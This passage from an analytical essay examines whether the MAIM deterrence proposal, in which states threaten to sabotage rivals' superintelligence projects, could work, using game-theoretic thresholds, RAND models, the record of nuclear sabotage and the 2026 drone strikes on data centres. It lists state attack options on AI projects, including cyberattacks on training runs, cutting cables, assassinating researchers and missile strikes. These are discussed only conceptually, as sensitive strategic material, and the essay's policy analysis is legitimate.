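The third row of the table corresponds to an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They argue that a state which halts its AI development loses essentially as much as the victim of a maiming attack, since both lose the programme. If so, F equals S, and a government that bids and fails is no worse off than if it had never tried, so it should try however small its chances.

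Karl Mueller makes a similar point about attacks on AI projects in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He notes that deterrence by denial depends on the attacker having a lot to lose by trying. An attacker that would lose almost nothing has little reason to hold back, even when success is very unlikely.

The objection is strongest against an arrangement that bans frontier AI altogether. MAIM's main red line rules out only fully autonomous AI research, so a government that stays below it keeps its data centres, chip supply and AI companies and can use them for everything else. In a maiming attack, a government could lose billions of dollars' worth of hardware that also served those permitted uses, as well as the money it had already spent on the bid. S should therefore be somewhat higher than F, though perhaps not by much if the sabotage only corrupts a training run that engineers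 can repeat.

F could even be higher than S, because a sabotaged government may rebuild and try again, and F should include the value of that second attempt. With a prize of 1,000, a 5 percent chance of winning later raises F from 30 to about 79, which is more than the arrangement is worth. Even the certainty of being stopped once would then not deter the first attempt. Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on how long the damage from sabotage lasts.

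In MIRI's critique of MAIM, David Abecassis doubts that delay alone would deter a state that believes the winner takes all. He argues that to be strong enough, the threat would probably have to include punishment that goes beyond the AI project.

The last row of the table shows why. Punishment that lowers F to −400 raises the loss from failing from 20 to 450, so odds against success of slightly more than 2 to 1 are enough to deter the government, down from more than 47 to 1. Reliable sabotage and harsh punishment can partly substitute for each other. To deter a government that values winning at 1,000, F has to be below about −56 if the rival stops nine bids in ten, and below −900 if it stops only half.

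Under mutual sabotage, a government is punished only if its bid for superintelligence fails. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage won't fear retaliation after it wins, because it expects that no rival will be able to harm it.

Punishment confined to the AI sector may also be too mild. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry in return for greater damage to the leader's. He concludes that deterring maiming attacks through punishment would probably require threatening the attacker's AI sector with more damage than the attack caused. The same problem applies to a bid by a country with a small AI industry, because there is less of it to destroy.

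War might make F as low as −400. Wildeford and Delaney reason that if superintelligence promised world domination, China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it, while the United States would rather concede some AI development than fight China. On this reasoning, a bid that ends in war is worse for Washington than the arrangement, so F is below S. But that ranking doesn't establish whether the chance of war is high enough for American leaders to give up the chance of winning. A threat of war also brings dangers of escalation that a threat of sabotage alone might avoid.

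### Caution, hardening and delay

Defenders of MAIM have several replies, including one from Abecassis himself. Governments are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment may deter them even if a bid is worthwhile on average.

Suppose a government cares equally about every doubling, so that going from 500 to 1,000 matters as much to it as going from 50 to 100. It still values the prize, but no longer treats it as twenty times more attractive than everything it already has. The threshold therefore falls from 98 to 85 percent for the enormous prize, and from 71 to 58 percent for the modest one.

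Abecassis doubts that such caution is reliable. Fear, ambition, domestic politics or the sense of an approaching crisis might lead governments to take risks over superintelligence that they would refuse elsewhere. He also points out that private firms do most of the work, so a bid could happen without a government ordering it. A government may let its companies continue because it fears that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning. He does not expect either country to be content with a status quo that might leave it inferior, and a leader who thinks that holding back will end in subjugation may see a bid as the cautious choice.

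Another reply, from Hendrycks and Khoja, is that a state determined to win would have to spend heavily on protecting its facilities even if nobody attacked them, leaving less for research. They add that fixing the weaknesses of today's AI projects would take a lot of time and make a developer less competitive.

Mueller's analysis of defensive measures supports them. The defender bears most of the burden in advance, by spending money, duplicating facilities and working less efficiently under strict security. An AI industry has many targets, and protecting only some of them may achieve little because the attacker can choose the weak points.

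If hardening lowers a government's payoff by *h*, the threshold becomes (W − S − *h*)/(W − F). An *h* of 10 lowers the threshold from 71 to 57 percent for the modest prize, but only from 98 to 97 percent for the enormous one. Hardening also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If the same hardening cuts that chance, *q*, from 80 to 50 percent, a government that the threat previously deterred from seeking the modest prize will now seek it. Hardening therefore strengthens deterrence only where it lowers the payoff a lot or protects poorly against sabotage. In a close race, the largest loss may be the time hardening takes.

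Hendrycks and Khoja's remaining reply is that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to prevent superintelligence. If a rival pursued superintelligence regardless of the consequences, they argue, escalating interference would still slow the project and show the rival how alarmed other states were and that they were prepared to go further. If the rival ignored this, hardened its facilities and refused to negotiate, those states would have ample evidence of its intentions before they considered anything more drastic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect mutual deterrence to slow both sides, whereas in a race each side speeds up in response to the other.

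These benefits do not rescue premise 2, because an arrangement has already failed if one side continues its bid under sabotage. They also reply that threats tied to an especially dangerous method, such as an intelligence recursion, would push a rival towards safer methods. This helps premise 2 more, because the threat then has only to make the forbidden method less attractive than the best permitted alternative. If slower, human-led research raises the value of staying within the arrangement from 50 to 70, the threshold for the modest prize falls from 71 to 43 percent. However, permitted research may bring both countries close enough to the red line to cross it quickly.

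### Two RAND models of the race

The discussion so far has held the rival's behaviour fixed while one government decides whether to bid. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models both governments' decisions. Two identical countries choose once, at the same time and with the same information, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. This first mover receives A, which is positive, and the other country receives B, which is also positive because that country can still adopt the technology.

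If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below 50 percent. Whenever at least one accelerates, both suffer a harm *c* from the added risk of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

The outcome depends on whether (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), the expected gain from being the only one to accelerate, exceeds *c*. If it does, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Either both keep to the baseline pace, which is better for each of them, or both accelerate. In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because it incurs *c* whether or not it does.

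With illustrative values of A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 20, so each country's loss from the shared risk must exceed 20 before restraint becomes stable. If A is 1,000, the loss must exceed 245. The winner-take-all belief thus makes restraint harder to sustain, as it does in the simpler model.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly, with a probability *p* in each round that nobody develops AGI yet. In the meantime both earn returns from ordinary progress. If each country has to commit to one pace until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

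((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*) < C − L,

where C is the return per round when both hold back and L is the return to a country that accelerates alone. Suppose the gain from accelerating is 20 and *c* is 5. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to pay only about 1.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to pay 15 more. Countries that expect AGI soon have little reason to care about the returns from waiting.

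The two sides can also punish each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If AGI seems distant enough, this threat keeps both from racing as long as each does better per round when both hold back than when both race. The threat works only if each side can detect that the other has accelerated, which is one reason Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

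In the model without sabotage, a country can punish its rival only by joining the race. One can add sabotage as an expected cost *k* for any country that accelerates. With a gain of 20 and a shared cost of 5, both countries still race if *k* is below 15. Between 15 and 20, they are in a coordination game. Above 20, each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does. The shared cost *c* cannot produce this last result, because it gives a country no reason to hold back once its rival has accelerated. A strong enough threat of sabotage could therefore give each side a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on trusting the other. If A is 1,000, however, *k* has to exceed 245.

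*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Philip Root, 2026), another RAND paper, does include sabotage and reaches a more pessimistic result. It starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each adopts a policy of sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated play and the possibility of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough and of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes competition and instability worse. Conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation appear only when the model includes accumulating risks to everyone, such as misuse, misaligned AI or proliferation.

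MAIM relies on each country threatening sabotage only if its rival makes a bid. If China sabotages American AI whether or not the United States holds back, holding back does not protect the United States. S then falls towards F, and the threshold rises towards 100 percent. If constant interference lowers S from 50 to 35, for example, the threshold for the modest prize rises from 71 to 93 percent. A threat to attack a bid therefore has to come with a believable promise to leave a rival alone if it doesn't make one. Root's result suggests that each government would be tempted to break that promise.

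The two papers also differ on repetition, which Abraham and colleagues find can sustain restraint but Root finds worsens the competition. Both find that fear of a shared catastrophe can make cooperation possible, and neither finds that the hope of winning does so.

### The "jackpot jinx"

According to an early objection to MAIM, known as the "jackpot jinx", MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, so the threat of sabotage produces no stable outcome. Nuclear war offers nobody a prize, whereas superintelligence might bring its first owner an enormous or even infinite one. In this argument, each state can cooperate by developing AI in moderation, defect by pursuing superintelligence, or attack its rival's project. If the prize is infinite, defecting always beats cooperating, and attacking also becomes more attractive than restraint.

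Taken literally, this is wrong. If defecting were always each side's best choice, mutual defection would be an equilibrium, though an alarming one. More generally, John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium, but the players may have to choose at random between their options.

MAIM can also work in equilibrium. Suppose China would rather sabotage an American bid than accept an American victory, and the sabotage's chance of success is above the threshold. The United States then expects sabotage and does not bid. If the same holds with the roles reversed, neither country can do better by starting a bid. Below the threshold, the expected result is a bid followed by sabotage, which is also an equilibrium but not a peaceful one.

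The objection depends mostly on treating the prize as infinite. Any chance of an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss, so a government that reasoned this way would ignore even a threat of nuclear retaliation. If it also counted human extinction as an infinite loss, its calculation would have no answer. A weaker version of the objection survives with finite numbers. The threshold approaches 100 percent as the prize grows, and reaches 99.8 percent at W = 10,000. An equilibrium with mutual restraint still exists in theory, but no real programme of sabotage could be that reliable.

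### What limits the size of the prize

Much therefore depends on whether the prize could be nearly as large as the winner-take-all belief implies. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence. This implies that the prize could not be that large, at least in military terms. In his account, nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape this danger, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence.

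A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate the chance of success without a realistic test. Hacking the rival's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, and states can isolate those systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to large lakes. IAPS also considers more speculative methods, such as tiny drones that block missile launchers with small explosions, and expects that dozens of warheads could survive for use in retaliation.

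Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and attackers could also smuggle small nuclear devices into a country or send them towards its ports in uncrewed underwater vehicles. Russia has already responded to American missile defence with a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon.

The economic gains from AGI would not change this. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of its adversaries, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country with superior AI could still lose to one that cared more about the outcome. He concludes that the prospect of a rival reaching AGI first does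 not justify panic or very dangerous policies.

Fearon accepts that the prize would be larger if AI could control the minds of a rival's leaders, and that AGI could help a country seize territory that mattered less to its nuclear-armed opponent. His case also rests on his judgement of what a superintelligence probably could not do, and a government may not want to stake its survival on it. Suppose the government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Fearon is right and winning is worth 100, and a 20 percent chance that he is wrong and winning is worth 1,000. The prize is then worth 280 on average and the threshold is 92 percent, so the temptation stays strong even though the government thinks Fearon is probably right.

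Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Scientists would have to test discoveries and manufacturers would have to build products, so many of the benefits would take years to arrive. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders who expect a sudden leap might act on that expectation anyway.

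The economic incentive to race remains under either argument. Barnett and Scher warn that if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive strategic advantage over each other, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

The small gap between the two countries' models is a more immediate limit. Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage because, as Hendrycks and Khoja noted in 2025, the United States and China are probably only months apart.

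With a rival so close, a bid that nobody stops may still fail to win. Suppose it has an even chance of winning outright, and otherwise both countries arrive at about the same time, an outcome worth 50 to each. The threshold for the modest prize falls from 71 to 56 percent, but for the enormous prize it falls only from 98 to 96 percent. F is also lower than it would be for a country with years to spare, because a leader with a short lead may fall behind if it loses six months to sabotage. This weakens the objection that being sabotaged leaves a country no worse off than stopping, at least if the rival keeps working in the meantime.

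Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could make a lead of months insurmountable. If AI research went ten times faster, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the earlier pace. A follower that began its own recursion three months later would speed up in the same way, so the leader would have to turn its advantage into usable power within those three months. The delays that Fearon and Mazarr expect in factories, laboratories and armed forces make this difficult, though a purely digital weapon might avoid some of them.

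A smaller prize reduces the temptation to pursue it, but also weakens the threat of sabotage. If both governments came to accept Fearon's argument, W might fall from 1,000 to 100 while *q* fell from 90 to 60 percent. The threat would fail in both cases, because it needs a *q* of 98 percent when W is 1,000 and 71 percent when W is 100.

The two governments may also value winning very differently. CNAS (2026) leaves open whether China is pursuing AGI at all or mainly wants to develop and spread useful but less capable AI. If winning is worth 100 to China and 1,000 to the United States, an 80 percent chance of sabotage will deter only China.

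## Whether sabotage can stop an AI project

Whether the threat of sabotage can deter a bid depends first on whether sabotage works, which is premise 3 of the argument. Most of MAIM's critics expect attacks to slow a project but not end it.

### Stopping, delaying and degrading

Sabotage stops a project if the developer gives up or can never finish. It delays a project if the developer finishes later than planned, and degrades it if the developer ends up with a weaker system or pays more for the same one.

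If the first to reach AGI wins, the threat of sabotage can deter a project without threatening to stop it permanently, as long as the delay would be longer than the project's lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If China sets the American project back by nine months and its own project is untouched, China leads by three months. If the United States then sets China's project back by nine months too, it regains its six-month lead. Had China delayed the American project by only four months, the United States would have stayed ahead.

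Repeated attacks can stop a project that a single attack would only delay. If each attack delays the project by six months and the rival can mount one every six months, the project never advances. With one such attack a year, it moves at half speed. In practice, later attacks would probably cause less delay, because each one reveals a weakness that the developer can repair.

Degrading a project is the least dependable of these results. The developer may conclude that its method has failed and abandon it, which would be as effective as stopping the project. But if it suspects sabotage, it will look for the fault and try again, and even a weakened system may be better than anything the rival has.

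### The case that AI projects are easy to sabotage

The leading AI projects depend on a few very large data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems of more than 100,000 AI chips that cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such data centres are too large and give off too much heat to move underground easily. Hendrycks and colleagues write that no current defence can protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles.

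The supply of chips is also vulnerable. Only a handful of companies can make the best ones, and much of the production is in Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply for months or years. They also call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax", which makes espionage and covert sabotage easier. Hendrycks and colleagues add that training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes. If a model turns out worse than expected, its developers may blame bad luck or a software error rather than sabotage.

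A state could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years. The total cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Engineers would have to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, and could hardly enlarge the site later if the project needed ten times as many chips. The rival could also sabotage the construction work or threaten something else. Burial would not protect the project against hackers or disloyal employees.

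These costs are a strong argument against burying the largest data centre in the world, but a weaker one against burying a smaller site, which Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say would be much simpler to cool. How far burial protects a project therefore depends on how much computing power a bid for AGI requires.

### Saved copies, spare sites and stolen models

Unlike most military targets, a data centre has a file as its most valuable product. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so if an attack corrupts it, MIRI points out, they can resume from the last good copy. Developers also track a model's performance closely during training, so MIRI expects them to notice interference well before the end. If they discover on day 60 of a 100-day training run that the model has been getting corrupted data since day 40, they lose 20 days, plus the time it takes to find and remove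 the cause.

The claim that unpredictable training hides sabotage implies a longer delay. If the developers take three months to realise that someone is interfering, they lose much more than 20 days. Covert sabotage thus works best against a developer with poor monitoring and poor security, and a government that took MAIM seriously would try to improve both.

Destroying the hardware does more damage, but Wildeford and Delaney argue that states can rebuild data centres or continue training elsewhere, and that distributed computing makes AI projects less dependent on any one location. Mazarr counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and says that neither the United States nor China could hit them all without nuclear weapons. He recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening American AI facilities to make such attacks even more difficult, which would amount to deliberately making premise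 3 false.

An attacker does not have to hit every target, though. An intelligence recursion, with thousands of AIs doing AI research, would run on the largest and best-connected clusters of chips, and hundreds of ordinary data centres may be poor substitutes. Mazarr's objection is decisive only if a developer can spread such a project over many sites without slowing it much.

Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model. A commenter on their article who defends MAIM replies that theft is arguably itself a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That is a fair point about a finished model, since the leader can hardly dominate a rival that has the same system. But theft does not stop the project, and it leaves two countries with the dangerous model instead of one. An attack on the original developer cannot reach the thief's copy, nor can it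 reach copies of a model that the developer has published for anyone to download. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have repeatedly published such models.

MIRI's David Abecassis reports that in two war games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the players in charge of the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which hacking, espionage or even missile strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The outcome also depends on how much damage a game's designers assume an attack will do.

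### What sabotage did to nuclear programmes

States have attacked other states' nuclear programmes several times, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to one such attack, Stuxnet.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. Scholars still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb, because the reactor was under international inspection and poorly suited to making weapons material. Saddam Hussein responded with a secret programme to enrich uranium instead. Its staff grew from a few hundred to several thousand, and it continued until the 1991 Gulf War, after which inspectors dismantled what was left.

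Stuxnet, malicious software generally attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, or roughly 1,000 machines. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months and by late 2013 had installed about 19,000, twice as many as before. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran then removed some 13,000 of them, far more than Stuxnet had damaged.

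In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists, and American bombers and missiles struck Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant built inside a mountain. The attacks badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again by March 2026.

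| Attack | What it destroyed | Estimated delay | What the programme did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | One reactor | Disputed, possibly none | Went into hiding and grew |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Almost none to two years | Replaced them and grew |
| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Much of Iran's enrichment capacity | A few months to two years | Shrank, and hid what remained from inspectors |

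None of these attacks ended the programme, although those of 2025 reduced it considerably. All three attackers were much stronger than their targets and could keep attacking with less fear of retaliation than China or the United States would have. On this record, a maiming attack would probably delay the project and drive it into secrecy.

But a delay matters more in an AI race than it did in these cases. Iran was not racing the United States, so a year's delay only postponed the problem. If the United States and China are only months apart, the same delay could put the leader behind. The nuclear record therefore weakens the claim that sabotage can stop an AI project, but it doesn't show that delaying one would be useless.

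Damage to an underground site is hard for an attacker to assess. Iran put Fordow inside a mountain to protect it, and the United States attacked it with bombs made for such targets, but the extent of the damage was disputed for months. A government that sabotages a buried AI project might not find out for a long time whether it has to attack again.

### Attacks on data centres in wartime

Until 2026, bombing a data centre was mostly an idea discussed in papers like *Superintelligence Strategy*. On 1 March that year, Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

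Drones directly hit two of the sites, both in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and a disrupted power supply. It divides its Emirati operation into three zones so that customers can keep running if one fails, but the attack took two offline. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments. About a dozen core cloud services failed, and Amazon advised customers to back up important data and move their work to unaffected regions, according to GDN Online's *Amazon cloud unit's data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*.

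These attacks support both sides of the argument about MAIM. A country with a much weaker air force than America's took large, modern data centres offline with drones, and the usual precaution of spreading work over several nearby zones was not enough. But Amazon's customers could move their work to its data centres elsewhere, and a laboratory with a saved copy of its model could do the same if it found enough free chips. The Gulf is also within easy range of Iran, whereas China and the United States would have to reach targets deep inside each other's territory.

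### How much hardware a bid needs

The case for sabotage assumes that a dangerous project requires vast amounts of hardware. In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that weakens this assumption. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year took under 10²⁶ FLOPs to train") quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated these figures.

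Training a model with 10^26 operations takes relatively little hardware. Analysts measure data centres in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs up to about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 25,000 H100s would finish the training in about 116 days. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the capacity of more than a million H100s. A developer that lost all but about 2 percent of that capacity could still train such a model in about four months.

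Algorithms also keep improving after an attack. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same level of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the factor at between 16 and 60 for developers who are catching up with a level that others have already reached. Suppose an attack leaves a fraction *r* of a project's computing power, the project cannot replace any of the rest, and requirements fall by a factor *g* each year. The project then has to wait

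log(1/*r*) / log(*g*) years

until what it has left is enough for the model it had planned.

| Computing power destroyed | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 99% | 31 months | 20 months | 13 months |

At the lowest rate of progress, an attacker has to destroy 90% of the hardware to delay the project by a little over a year. The higher rates apply less clearly to a bid for superintelligence, because a leader has nobody to catch up with.

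The table may still understate the delay, because research on algorithms also takes a great deal of computing power. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers. A laboratory that lost its data centres would lose its experiments as well as its training runs, so *g* would fall too. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume in their model that investment in computing drives algorithmic progress, so that slower growth in investment slows progress.

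Their model assumes that AI systems do not improve themselves through better software alone, a possibility that matters a great deal for MAIM. McCandlish thinks progress may accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. If that happened, an attack on hardware would be least effective against the kind of project MAIM is supposed to stop. But running the thousands of AI researchers in an intelligence recursion would take far more chips than training one model.

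Commenters on the forum LessWrong drew similarly mixed conclusions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) opens by calling Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another commenter infers that secret projects are easier than people had thought. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but not necessarily the strongest, which may well have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that even with the latest algorithms, a developer would need about 10^26 operations to match the first version of Fable, Anthropic's most capable line of models.

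For premise 3, the difference between 10^26 operations and three or four times as many matters little, because a data centre much smaller than the largest ones can perform either number. An attacker that destroys the few biggest sites can slow a rival's research and deprive it of a large recursion, but cannot count on preventing the rival from training another frontier model.

### Unequal targets

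The available figures suggest that the US and China could not do each other about the same amount of damage, although the word "mutual" in MAIM implies that they could. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales to assess one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its capacity at about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. They also searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed it.

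Horinger is about as large as the world's biggest AI data centre was in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then, and that sites belonging to Anthropic and Amazon, to Microsoft and to Meta have held it. If an American developer lost the largest site and had to move to one half the size, its new site would match the record from seven months earlier. That would be a real setback, but China would have to hit several such sites to cause a larger one.

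The totals are similarly lopsided. In 2025 *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers it covered, and China had 15 percent. China would have had to destroy four fifths of the American share to reduce it to the size of its own. The gap is smaller for data centres of all kinds. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the United States has 56 gigawatts of capacity and China has more than 24, and they track over 1,000 facilities in China. China therefore has fewer AI chips than the United States, but many buildings in which it could hide or disperse them.

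China would also take longer to recover. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. If both companies devoted their whole output to replacing equal losses, Huawei would need almost a year to replace what Nvidia could replace in two weeks. Horinger alone holds about 11 percent of the Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's main AI chip, that Cottier and Bye estimate were available by August 2026. The financial loss would be modest by industry standards, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost of the site at $6.4 billion.

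China does have some advantages. The United States gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, which is within easy reach of Chinese forces, so a conflict might cut off Nvidia's much larger output just when it was needed. A blockade would hurt China less, because export controls have already forced it to manage without the best foreign chips. A country that is behind can also use the leader's published research and stolen models, and an attack on Chinese data centres would not take those away. Because the leading American companies do their most advanced work at a few very large sites, an attack on those sites might disrupt recursive self-improvement even if it left most American computing power intact.

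Both countries can therefore damage each other's AI projects, but the United States can probably do more lasting damage with fewer attacks. This is a problem for MAIM because, on present evidence, American leaders believe more firmly that the winner takes all and have more hope of acting on that belief. Suppose China could destroy half of the computing power behind an American project, and the United States could destroy nine tenths of the computing power behind a Chinese one. If the computing power required fell sixfold each year and neither side replaced its lost chips, the American project would lose about five months and the Chinese project about fifteen. If the United States were six months ahead, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025, it would still be ahead after the Chinese attack, even without retaliating.

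## Whether either side would carry out the threat

A threat of sabotage deters a government only if it believes its rival would carry it out, which is premise 4 of the argument. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so attacking either would be dangerous. The threat is still easier to believe in one respect than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotaging an unfinished AI project could prevent a loss, while retaliation can't save cities that have already been destroyed. Whether a country would attack depends on how much loss it could prevent and how much harm the attack would bring on itself.

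### When an attack is worth its cost

Suppose a government thinks that a rival's bid, left alone, will succeed with probability π, and that being dominated would cost it L. An attack has a chance e of working and costs K, which includes the risk of escalation. If the government does nothing, it expects to lose πL. If it attacks, it expects to lose (1 − e)πL + K. Attacking is therefore the better choice when

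e × π × L > K.

These numbers are again illustrative. If e = 0.5, L = 1,000 and K = 200, the government attacks once π exceeds 40 percent. A sceptic who puts L at 50 never attacks, because even against a bid certain to succeed, the attack prevents a loss of 25 on average and causes a loss of 200.

The winner-take-all belief makes the threat more credible. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) found that the danger of a preventive attack is greatest when leaders believe AGI will give whoever gets it first a decisive and lasting advantage, though they think an attack much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do. The newsletter Import AI argues that this finding creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining to leaders how much powerful AI could change may make war more likely, but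 not telling them seems crazy.

L also depends on what a government expects a dominant rival to do. Oscar Delaney, in an IAPS essay on deterrence, notes that a United States able to defeat anyone might still leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from rapid economic growth and a few surviving Chinese warheads could still reach American cities. But Beijing could hardly count on this. The United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests, and a promise it made before becoming dominant might not bind it afterwards. As a possible safeguard, Delaney mentions training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same rule, though Washington may not want to accept that much constraint.

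A government can also steal from a rival's project instead of attacking it. Katzke and Futerman describe the dilemma this creates for the United States. If China can steal an American project's research, the project speeds China up, and if it can't, it may turn to force. Under the rule above, theft lowers L, because China has less to fear if it has a copy of the American model. If L falls from 1,000 to 300, the attack saves at most 150 and is no longer worth 200. Better security at American laboratories could therefore make a Chinese attack more likely. For this reason, IAPS suggests that supporters of MAIM should not push for the highest level of cybersecurity.

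### Mild attacks and severe ones

States have many ways to attack, and K varies enormously between them. Delaney lists attacks China might make, in decreasing order of likelihood. The list starts with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, then sabotage that nobody can trace to Beijing, such as secretly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers come next, followed by conventional missile strikes and tactical nuclear strikes. The least likely is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the United States.

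The table compares two points on such a scale, with L still at 1,000.

| Attack | Chance of working (e) | Cost (K) | Better than doing nothing if π exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 20% | 20 | 10% |
| Missile strike | 70% | 400 | 57% |

A government that can choose only one of the two attacks will choose the missile strike only when π exceeds 76 percent, not as soon as it passes 57 percent. Compared with the cyberattack, the strike prevents an extra 0.5 × π × 1,000 in expected losses but causes an extra 380. Below 76 percent, the government prefers the cyberattack, even though it will probably fail.

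To deter a bid for even the modest prize considered earlier, MAIM needs a better than 71 percent chance of stopping it, if a failed bid brings no further punishment. The threat of a cyberattack is credible, but the attack's chance of success is far below that. A missile strike comes close to 71 percent, but the threat to launch one is much less credible.

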